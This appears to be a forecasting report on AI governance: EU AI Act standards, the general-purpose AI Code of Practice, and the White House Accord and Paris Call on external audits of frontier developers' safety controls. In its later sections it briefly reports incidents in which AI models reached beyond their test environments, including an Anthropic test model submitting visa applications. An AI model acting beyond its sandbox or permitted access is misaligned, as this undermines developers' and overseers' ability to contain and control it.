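In the practised incident-reporting question, for example, the weighted mean was 57, and published accounts begin at 75, 18 points higher. In the EU data, half of the misses were larger than 14 points. If misses are as likely to be too high as too low, there is about a 25 percent chance of a result above 71, which is 14 points above the mean, and perhaps a 20 percent chance of reaching 75.

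The developers might accept a rule on publication and not follow it. The Seoul and White House figures suggest a 55 percent chance that they would follow it. Multiplying that by the 20 percent chance that they accept a rule gives 11 percent. They could also publish enough accounts without a shared rule. If the chance of that is 5 percent in the other 80 percent of cases, it adds 4 percent, which brings the forecast to about 15 percent.

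None of these inputs is precise, but anyone who disagrees with the forecast can say which one they would change. For example, raising the chance of a publication rule from 20 percent to 40 percent would raise the forecast to 25 percent.

### The CIA's experience and the argument about it

Bueno de Mesquita's older model has a much better reputation than its EU results suggest, mainly because of its use at the CIA. Stanley Feder, a former analyst there, reported that it was right about 90 percent of the time. *The New Nostradamus* quotes him saying the agency tested it on "scores of issues" before the events happened. The questions included what the Philippines would do about American military bases and who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. The agency's own country experts supplied the stakeholder scores.

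Feder also valued the model for organising an analyst's thinking. Changing the inputs produced a list of political factors to watch and made it harder to assume that the future would look like the past. If the predicted outcome was far from a prime minister's position, Feder took that as a sign that the government might fall.

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, objected that the experts who supplied the scores had also been right 90 percent of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies in *Judging Judgment* (2010) that Green left out the more important comparison. Both the model and the experts usually got the general direction right, but Feder found that the model predicted the exact outcome about 60 percent of the time and the experts half as often, and when the two disagreed, the model was right.

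If Feder's figures are accurate, putting the experts' knowledge through a formula improved the predictions a good deal. But Bueno de Mesquita acknowledges that most of the published assessments leave out how accuracy was measured, so outsiders can't repeat them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run large forecasting competitions, made a different criticism, that a hit rate means little unless we know how hard the questions were. A weather forecaster who always predicts a dry day in Phoenix will also have an excellent record. Tetlock also doubted that beating individual experts was much of an achievement. In *Reading tarot on K Street*, he writes that most forecasters in his competitions could not outperform a simple rule that predicts "more of the same".

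Bueno de Mesquita answered with a test against that kind of rule. He took data from 1980 on about 100 countries and used his newer model to predict how democratic each would be in every year from 1981 to 2008. The simple rule said that each country would stay as it was in 1980. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average misses were:

| Period | Newer challenge model | No change since 1980 |
|---|---|---|
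| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 |

The model did better over the long run, even though it used only data from 1980. But Bueno de Mesquita designed it long after the Cold War had ended, when he knew that many countries had become democracies. The result is therefore weaker evidence than a forecast made in 1980 would have been.

The first row is the most relevant to standards. For ten years, assuming that nothing would change gave an average error half the size of the model's. Most questions about AI standards close within a year or two, and AI policy can change faster than a country's form of government. Still, a forecaster who predicts that a standard will replace the status quo by a given date should be able to name the decision that will bring about the change and the date it is due.

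### Acting out the negotiation

Some of the best results in forecasting conflicts came from students role-playing the people involved. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) used eight real disputes with the names disguised, including a takeover battle between two American telephone companies and a confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Each participant chose the most likely decision from a short list.

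Picking at random would have been right 28 percent of the time. Students relying on their own judgement were right 31 percent of the time, and so were 23 experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. When groups of students role-played the people in a dispute and negotiated with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 62 percent of the time, and they were more accurate than the game theorists on all eight disputes.

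Few people would have predicted this result. When Green asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be, their median guess was 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for role-play. Game theorists with more experience were no more accurate, and neither were those who spent more time on a forecast.

Critics of Green's earlier work had suggested that game theory might suit some kinds of conflict better than others, so he added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had themselves chosen to study. The game theorists improved to 39 percent on these, but the role-players scored 63 percent. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argues that the design of the original study favoured game theory. He has worked with Green on related research, so he isn't a neutral judge.

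Interaction between role-players seems to matter more than the effort to see things from another side. In *Role Thinking*, naval postgraduates and university students thought through how each party in nine conflicts would view the situation. The naval students were right 31 percent of the time and the university students 33 percent. Groups who acted out the same conflicts were right 60 percent of the time. One person imagining a regulator's reaction may miss an objection that someone playing the regulator and defending its budget would raise within minutes.

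Eight or nine disputes are a small sample, and most of Green's had only a few parties, while a standard can involve dozens. The game theorists also worked as they saw fit, often for less than 40 minutes, and didn't have the detailed expert scores that the CIA fed into Bueno de Mesquita's model. The results still give an analyst a good reason to check the model's calculation with a role-play, but they don't show that the model fails.

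For the testing standard, five people could each receive one actor's goals and powers and negotiate for an hour without seeing the predicted result. Several groups should do this, because Green predicted the right decision in seven of the eight disputes by combining the role-players' answers. If most groups settled near 30 when the table's prediction was 57, the analyst should find out what the people playing developers threatened or offered, and whether real developers could do the same.

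### Scoring the forecast

Once the question closes, the Brier score measures how good the forecast was. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave the practised incident-reporting question 15 percent would score 0.15², or about 0.02, if the developers failed to publish enough accounts, and 0.85², or about 0.72, if they succeeded. Someone who says 50 percent gets 0.25 either way.

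A confident forecast therefore scores better when it is right and much worse when it is wrong, as Providence (2016) explains in a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book with Dan Gardner. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. If the true chance is 15 percent, a forecaster who says so will average 0.13 over many such questions, while one who rounds down to zero will average a worse 0.15.

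The forecaster can learn very little from one score, because an event with a 15 percent chance sometimes happens. After twenty or thirty questions, the forecaster can compare their average score with the one they would have got by using base rates alone. If the two are about the same, mapping the actors, vetoes and coalitions has not made the forecasts more accurate.

### When to redraw the map

Much of the news about a standard changes only one or two scores. An accident or an election may raise or lower an actor's attention, and the analyst can correct that column and recalculate in a few minutes. Other events make the old table misleading, and the analyst should start again when:

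- a new draft changes what the standard requires, so that the positions no longer fit the scale
- an actor gains or loses a veto
- a law, a court ruling or a competitor's decision changes the status quo
- somebody else takes over the drafting
- an important member leaves a coalition, or a powerful outsider joins it

It helps to work out beforehand which changes would matter most. In the five-actor example, the regulator is worth watching closely. If it dropped the issue, perhaps after a change of government, the weighted median would fall from 60 to 30, as it does when the developers' influence doubles.

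The passing of time is also evidence. If a standard has to pass four steps in a year and has passed none after nine months, its chances have fallen even if nobody has spoken against it. The analyst should keep the earlier forecasts, with their dates, and score them too. If only the last forecast is scored, a forecaster who gave a failed standard an 80 percent chance in January and 5 percent on the last day will look much more accurate than they were.

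## Mapping the European standards under the AI Act

The EU's standards for AI suit the blocking step well because each draft must get past national standards bodies from 34 countries and then the European Commission. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, and the first one gained legal effect in October 2026. The standards cover high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's term for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Companies that train general-purpose models have a separate Code of Practice, which went through a much shorter process.

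### From request to citation

The process starts when the European Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies. Seven of their 34 member countries, including Britain and Türkiye, are outside the EU. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, whose experts write the drafts. The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas: risk management, datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the rules).

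| Stage | Who decides | How they can block |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission, then CEN and CENELEC | The Commission can decline to ask, and the two bodies can decline to accept |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21's working groups | They can keep objecting, which delays the draft |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | They can vote no |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies | They can vote no |
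| Assessment | The Commission | It can refuse to cite the standard in the Official Journal |
| After citation | The European Parliament or a member state, then the Commission | Either can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation |
| Use | Companies | They can ignore the standard and show in another way that they comply |

At both votes, a draft passes only if enough national members vote yes and their countries contain enough people. In recent years the internal rules of CEN and CENELEC have set the thresholds at 55 percent of the votes cast and 65 percent of the population of the countries voting, ignoring abstentions. If 30 countries vote and 20 say yes, the draft has 67 percent of the votes, but it still fails if the other ten countries contain 40 percent of the people. Large countries therefore have more power to block a European standard than an ISO one,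 since ISO counts every country equally.

The Commission has no vote on the standards but is the last player that can veto them. A company that follows a standard is presumed to comply with the law only if the Commission has cited that standard. A 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about building materials, also obliges the Commission to monitor the drafting of standards and check the final text.

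The European Commission checks draft standards well before it decides whether to accept them. It told an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its staff attend JTC 21 as observers, partly to catch faults that would otherwise lead to a rejection. About a dozen officials reviewed every draft in February 2025, and JTC 21 also sends its drafts to the Commission before the public enquiry. These checks should give JTC 21's experts a fair idea of what the Commission will accept, making a late rejection less likely, but they add to the time each draft takes.

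Companies don't have to use a cited standard, but citation has an effect similar to a liability shift. If a company follows the standard, the authorities have to show that its system breaks the law. A company that doesn't follow it has to show that its system complies, which usually costs more.

### Missed deadlines

JTC 21's secretariat gave EU governments a timeline in a September 2025 presentation, which the Council of the EU published as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), produced with members of JTC 21, gave an earlier forecast. The table compares these and later plans with what happened.

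| When the plan was made | What was expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The requested standards by April 2025 | None was ready |
| April 2025 | Drafts out for consultation over the summer | The first major enquiry began in the autumn |
| Mid-2025 | The requested standards by August 2026 | One was ready |
| October 2025 | The key standards by the end of 2026 | One had legal effect by late October 2026 |

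The secretariat attributed the delays to the complexity of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. It has an interest in that explanation, but Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives similar reasons. He adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas where nobody had yet worked out good practice.

Other EU standards have been late too. According to Leon Smith, the revision of the cement standard has taken more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some cybersecurity duties until 2025, so nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments. These cases show that a European standard can run years behind schedule without AI companies sabotaging it, but they don't show how often standards are late, because Smith picked them for being late.

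### The first standard and its two votes

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took two exceptional steps to speed up the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then see them for information and final comments. The second step allowed a draft that passed its public enquiry to skip the formal vote.

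Both steps left fewer chances to block a draft, but each gave members a reason to object. Most experts would now see six of the texts only when they were nearly complete. If a draft skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard. Normally a national body can vote yes at the enquiry, ask for changes, and vote no later if it doesn't get them. Under the new rule, a body that wanted changes in the first version had good reason to vote no at the enquiry.

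EN 18286, on quality management, was the first draft on which the national bodies faced this choice. It sets out how an AI provider should organise itself to meet the Act, from design and data management to monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed both tests and attracted 1,288 comments. The failure fits the incentive to vote no early, though the national bodies may simply have disliked the text.

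JTC 21 arranged a five-day meeting in London in early March to go through disputed comments. Because the draft had failed its enquiry, it couldn't skip the formal vote. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) confirms that the vote closed on 11 June 2026. Anyone who read only the October announcement could easily have assumed there was no final vote.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July.

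In June the catalogue labelled EN 18286 "Not Harmonized", but in July CEN-CENELEC called it a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC was right in the sense that EU law uses the word for any European standard that a recognised body adopts at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. But the standard gave companies no presumption of compliance until the Commission cited it. Digital Policy Alert records that the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, and Ingenieros.es, a Spanish engineering portal, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

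EN 18286 was cited eight and a half months after its enquiry ended, even though it had failed the enquiry. A lost vote at that stage is therefore more likely to delay a standard than to stop it. However, EN 18286 covers how a company manages itself, which is also what auditors checked in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. A company could follow it and still sell a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly. The drafts on risk, bias and accuracy address such harms more directly, and companies may fight harder over them.

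### The postponement of high-risk duties

The Act's main duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amendment that postponed them. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that systems used in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, has until August 2028, a year later than before. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system still took effect in August 2026.

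*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late standards as one reason for the delay. It also mentions that national governments had been slow to set up authorities and systems for checking products, so the standards committee was only partly responsible.

Before the postponement, a company that helped to stall a standard risked having to comply with the law in August 2026 without the easiest way of showing that it did. The postponement meant that a missing standard would do the company almost no harm for another 16 months, so a company that would rather have no duties at all could ask for another round of comments with little risk.

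Companies that had done little to prepare gained the most from the delay, because they could put off the expense. National authorities and JTC 21 also gained time. Companies that had prepared early lost some of their advantage over rivals. Job applicants and other people these systems assess have to wait longer for protection. This doesn't prove that the companies that gained caused the delay. To find out, a forecaster would need to see their comments on the drafts, but JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential.

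The Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. This would have rewarded stalling, because delaying a standard could also have delayed the duties. A fixed date is safer, but the EU has already moved one date because standards were late, so companies may reasonably hope it will move the next one.

### Who sits on JTC 21

A lack of public records makes it hard to list the actors behind the drafts. JTC 21's secretariat says the committee's members come from more than 20 countries and include large and small businesses, researchers, consumer groups and other NGOs, but it does not give the share from each. A committee survey in spring 2025 received 146 responses from 195 eligible participants, but ETUC's newsletter cautions that respondents may not be representative.

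Trade unions, consumer groups and some other public-interest bodies have special access that lets them join any working group as experts and comment during both the enquiry and the formal vote (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). They are only observers in the committee itself. They can help write a draft but can't vote it down, so they need to persuade national bodies to object.

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, an NGO that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that "a few large companies" dominated AI standard-setting. The NGO wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants reveal their clients. It had already asked for the affiliations in May, and the Commission replied in late August that it held no documents listing them. The complaint is plausible, because large companies can most easily spare staff for years of meetings, but outsiders can't check it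 without the membership list. The Commission does receive reports every six months on how CEN and CENELEC are including small businesses and public-interest groups.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had any legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies. In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), she found no maladministration. In her view the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, and it reviews the substance of their work before approving it.

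The European Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions, which her office publicised on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission can decline the suggestions, so the inquiry created no new veto. It might matter indirectly if the Commission responds by having the drafters' affiliations published, because national bodies and journalists could then see which companies had written which drafts.

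### Faster procedures and a fallback

CEN and CENELEC have begun changing their normal procedures too. CEN-CENELEC's *The EN Development Process* (2026) advertises training in September and October 2026 on shorter voting phases. In November they approved a new type of document, the European Agile Specification, which should reach the market faster than a full standard. Shorter votes will save some time, but most of the delay to the AI standards came before any vote, while experts were arguing about the drafts.

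The Commission wants to go further and is revising the EU's main law on standards as part of a package called the European Product Act. It counts slow standard-setting among the ten worst barriers to trade inside the EU, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives* by KAN, a German body that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation. KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* reported that the Commission planned to present its proposal around the end of September 2026. Parliament and the national governments must agree on a proposal before it becomes law, so this reform will probably come too late to help most of the current AI drafts.

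The reform's fallback rules could matter more. When a suitable standard is missing, some EU laws, including the AI Act, let the Commission write its own "common specifications", which give companies a similar presumption of compliance. This reduces what anyone can expect to gain by stalling. Suppose a company prefers a testing rule at 4 on a scale of 0 to 10, and the committee's draft is at 6. The company is better off stalling if the alternative is no rule and it can meet the law in some other way, but it should accept the draft if the alternative is a Commission text at 9.

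The Commission's threat to write its own specifications works only if companies believe it could produce a usable text. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), points to a copyright problem. Standards bodies own and sell their texts, so the Commission would risk legal disputes if it copied international standards without paying, but leaving them out may cause European rules to diverge from those used elsewhere. Until the EU settles this, companies have less reason to take the threat seriously.

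### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

Far fewer parties could veto the rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. Independent experts chosen by the Commission drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, and no national bodies had to vote on it. The experts finished it in July 2025, after less than a year, whereas EN 18286 took about 41 months to get from the first request to citation.

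Disputes about influence continued even with fewer vetoes. Two NGOs claimed that large technology companies had better access to the drafting than others and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, June 2025). Access to the drafters matters more when a company can't vote against a text but can still try to shape it.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

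The advertisers who refused to honour Do Not Track could carry on as before, but Meta still had to obey the AI Act after refusing to sign the Code, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models apply whether or not a company signs. Meta gave up a ready-made way of showing that it complied, but avoided endorsing the drafters' reading of the law. It gave up less protection than it would have by rejecting a harmonised standard, because the Code carries no presumption of compliance.

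The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that wider enforcement of the Act began the same day. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This raises both the chance of getting caught and the penalty, which were close to zero under the early Responsible Care programme.

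The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, gives detailed advice on the Code's commitment on who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. Signatories must assign four jobs: overseeing the risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving independent assurance. They must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power. The report includes a checklist that would help an outsider tell whether a company has assigned the jobs or only promised to.

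The signatures and the advice put the Code at the "announced" level. Stronger evidence would be a Commission request that forced a company to change its testing, or an official finding that a signatory had kept its commitments. Meta's conduct will be particularly informative because it did not sign. If it does much the same safety work as the signatories, the law probably matters more than signing the Code.

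### The odds for the next standards

The risk management draft is the most important to watch, because several of the Act's other duties depend on finding the risks first. JTC 21 finished this draft, prEN 18228, in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before its enquiry. In February 2026, drafts on human oversight and on accuracy were at a similar stage, and a draft on logging was already in its enquiry. Two more, on bias and datasets, were due to reach the Commission by 15 June. Between late October and 20 November 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced new standards for boats, drones and cybersecurity, but none for the AI Act.

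The probabilities below are this report's estimates, made on 5 December 2026. The Official Journal settles all three questions.

| Question | Probability |
|---|---|
| Will the Official Journal cite a second standard for high-risk AI under the AI Act by 30 June 2027? | 55% |
| Will it cite the risk management standard by 2 December 2027? | 70% |
| Will cited standards cover all ten requested areas by 2 December 2027? | 15% |

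For the first question, a draft that moved as fast as EN 18286 would need to have finished its enquiry by mid-October 2026. A draft that passed its enquiry could finish that stage later, because it could skip the formal vote. Four drafts had a realistic chance of meeting that timetable, which raises the odds that at least one will. But they rely on many of the same experts and Commission reviewers, so they could easily all be late. The estimate stays close to even because the committee has a record of missing dates.

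The estimate for risk management is 70 percent, rounded from 72. It is the product of an 85 percent chance that the national bodies approve the standard and CEN-CENELEC publishes it by the end of August 2027, and an 85 percent chance that the Commission then cites it in time. The Commission took about eleven weeks to cite EN 18286 after publication, so three months should be enough if officials have no serious objection. The estimate would fall to about 50 percent if the draft failed its enquiry in 2027, since there would be little time to revise it.

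Full coverage is much less likely because nine more areas, including cybersecurity and conformity assessment, would have to get through, and a single unresolved dispute would leave a gap. The EU could also postpone the duties again, which would remove much of the pressure to finish. A formal proposal to postpone them would be a good reason to lower all three estimates.

Citation would still not show that companies use the standards. Most companies will probably wait until shortly before the duties apply, as American shops did with chip terminals. A forecasting question about use should therefore close no earlier than the end of 2028 and be about how many providers in a named sector can show an assessment against the cited standards.

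## Mapping the White House Accord and the Paris Call

American AI companies promised to accept outside audits through a much quicker process than Europe's. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord is a voluntary pledge about safety controls, the measures a developer uses to limit what its models can do and to notice when they misbehave. Six weeks later, ten companies and six governments signed a declaration in Paris that also supports outside checks. This section applies the whole method to predict whether independent external audits of safety controls will become a norm among frontier developers by the end of 2027.

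### How the Accord arose

*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. He was sitting next to the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang gathered support among the guests, and he and some officials helped shape the text.

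Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

The companies and the White House were under pressure at the time. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. In a poll in The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026), 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The midterm elections were also five weeks away.

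Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
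3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and hears from the auditors.

The Accord has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law.

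The White House Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) sets out the schedule. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The schedule includes no deadline for finishing an audit.

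The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they are supposed to check. The companies and officials have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of Semafor's reporting. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract that barely specifies what the auditor must do.

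### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions.

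The declaration remained open to new signatures, and the published version changed within a day. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, leaves out the developer Sakana AI, and adds "verification" to a list of urgent priorities. A forecaster who plans to settle a question with this text should save a dated copy.

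The Paris Call is weaker than the Accord on audits. Developers promise to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A developer that has never used an outside evaluator could keep that promise without changing anything. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

The Paris Call could still help auditors indirectly. Its signatories agreed to work on common technical standards and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they follow through, auditors will have something to measure a company against, which the Accord does not yet give them.

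OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Paris Call. Because signing requires little of a company, signing both is weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic want stricter audits than the other companies do.

### Making the question checkable

The forecasts below cover seven American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX. Nvidia is not among them because its main business is selling chips. "Nearly all" means at least six of the seven.

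- **Announced:** the company has publicly promised regular outside audits of its safety controls.
- **Practised:** an outside auditor has finished an audit and delivered a report to the company, and the company or the auditor has confirmed this with a date. A signed contract is not enough.
- **Verified:** the auditor has published a signed finding on whether the controls work, with its scope and exclusions. The auditor must not have helped to design the controls. An unfavourable finding counts, because the forecast is about auditing.

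Five of the seven have already reached the announced level by signing the Accord. The norm level almost by definition cannot be reached by the end of 2027, because it takes several years to establish. It also has to include developers outside the United States.

### Congress and the states

Members of Congress proposed mandatory audits well before the Accord. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, four leading developers would have been audited twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

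In July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which also required independent audits. It was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor.

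*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills that now matter most. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would check the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
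| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and liability for harm that models do to others |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a big change since June. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. Its sponsors announced the outline on 19 November, seven weeks after the Accord (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should help all three get hearings.

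Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, it might come too late for this forecast. Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, so if it passed in January 2027, most of the duties it places on developers would start in mid-2028.

States can act sooner. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a new model, though it does not require them to hire an auditor. New York and Illinois have similar laws. An audit requirement in one large state could reach all seven companies, because none would want to stop doing business there.

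### The actor table

The positions use this scale:

- 0: no shared expectation of an outside audit
- 25: each company hires an auditor and chooses the scope and criteria
- 50: shared rules set out who may audit and what they must check, and the government sees the result
- 75: the auditor also publishes a signed finding
- 100: government staff test the controls and can block a release

| Actor | Position | Influence | Attention | Weight |
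|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord signatories | 30: they promised audits, but gain from choosing the auditor and scope | 90: they control access to their models and records | 60%: audits matter, but so do products and funding | 54 |
| Microsoft and Amazon | 35: Microsoft accepted the looser Paris wording, and Amazon's view is unclear | 40: they are two of the seven developers | 30%: neither joined the main pledge | 12 |
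| White House and its task force | 35: Trump favours self-policing, but his officials have set dates | 100: they can summon the companies, and the president can veto a bill | 50%: they have met the companies and set deadlines | 50 |
| Congress | 70: all three bills go further than the Accord | 90: it can make audits compulsory | 30%: it has many other disputes | 27 |
| States with frontier AI laws | 60: they have chosen public duties over private promises | 50: they can bind companies that operate there | 40%: they have laws to enforce and improve | 20 |
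| Audit firms | 65: shared rules would bring them work | 20: developers choose whom to hire | 80%: this could be a large new market | 16 |
| Investors | 40: they fear a disaster, but want quick releases | 50: they supply money and sit on boards | 10%: growth usually comes first | 5 |
| Critics | 90: they want compulsory, independent audits | 20: they need officials or the press to act | 90%: this is a main demand | 18 |
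| Chinese developers | 10: they have shown little interest in American audits | 20: competition from them is an argument against delay | 10%: the Accord does not bind them | 2 |

These scores are rough judgements. Congress's position is probably the least certain, since 70 describes the sponsors better than the senators whose votes they would need. Someone who scored a typical member might choose 50.

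The critics' score comes from ARI (2026), a letter to Senate leaders from organisations including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute. They asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and for state laws to be kept. The investors are hardest to score because they rarely state a view on audits. They do have political access. The Straits Times reports that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025.

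### Who writes the rules and who can block them

Zuckerberg set the agenda for the Accord by writing the draft. The signatories now have the same power over the details, because they are drafting their own minimum standards and meeting to agree on best practices. Officials can object, but they will mostly be reacting to the companies' drafts. From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote in Congress, so the companies will no longer be the only ones writing proposals.

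The companies also have a veto over implementation. The forecasts require six of the seven developers, so any two can prevent a yes outcome by refusing an audit, narrowing its scope until it is meaningless, or delaying it past December 2027. Audit firms have a smaller veto, because a careful firm may decline to sign a finding if it cannot see enough evidence.

The president is the main veto player for federal law, since neither party is close to holding the two thirds of each chamber needed to override him. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Critics and investors have no veto. Chinese developers cannot block an agreement among seven American companies, but they could easily stop audits from becoming a worldwide norm.

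### What each signatory gains

The signatories probably gained more in reputation than from any costs the Accord puts on their rivals.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the most to gain because they had disclosed serious incidents and needed to show a response. Anthropic's problems continued after the signing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, which prompted the task force's first action. Meta also had an incident, and it got to choose the accord's wording. It had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice and did not join the Paris Call, so it seems to prefer rules it can help write.

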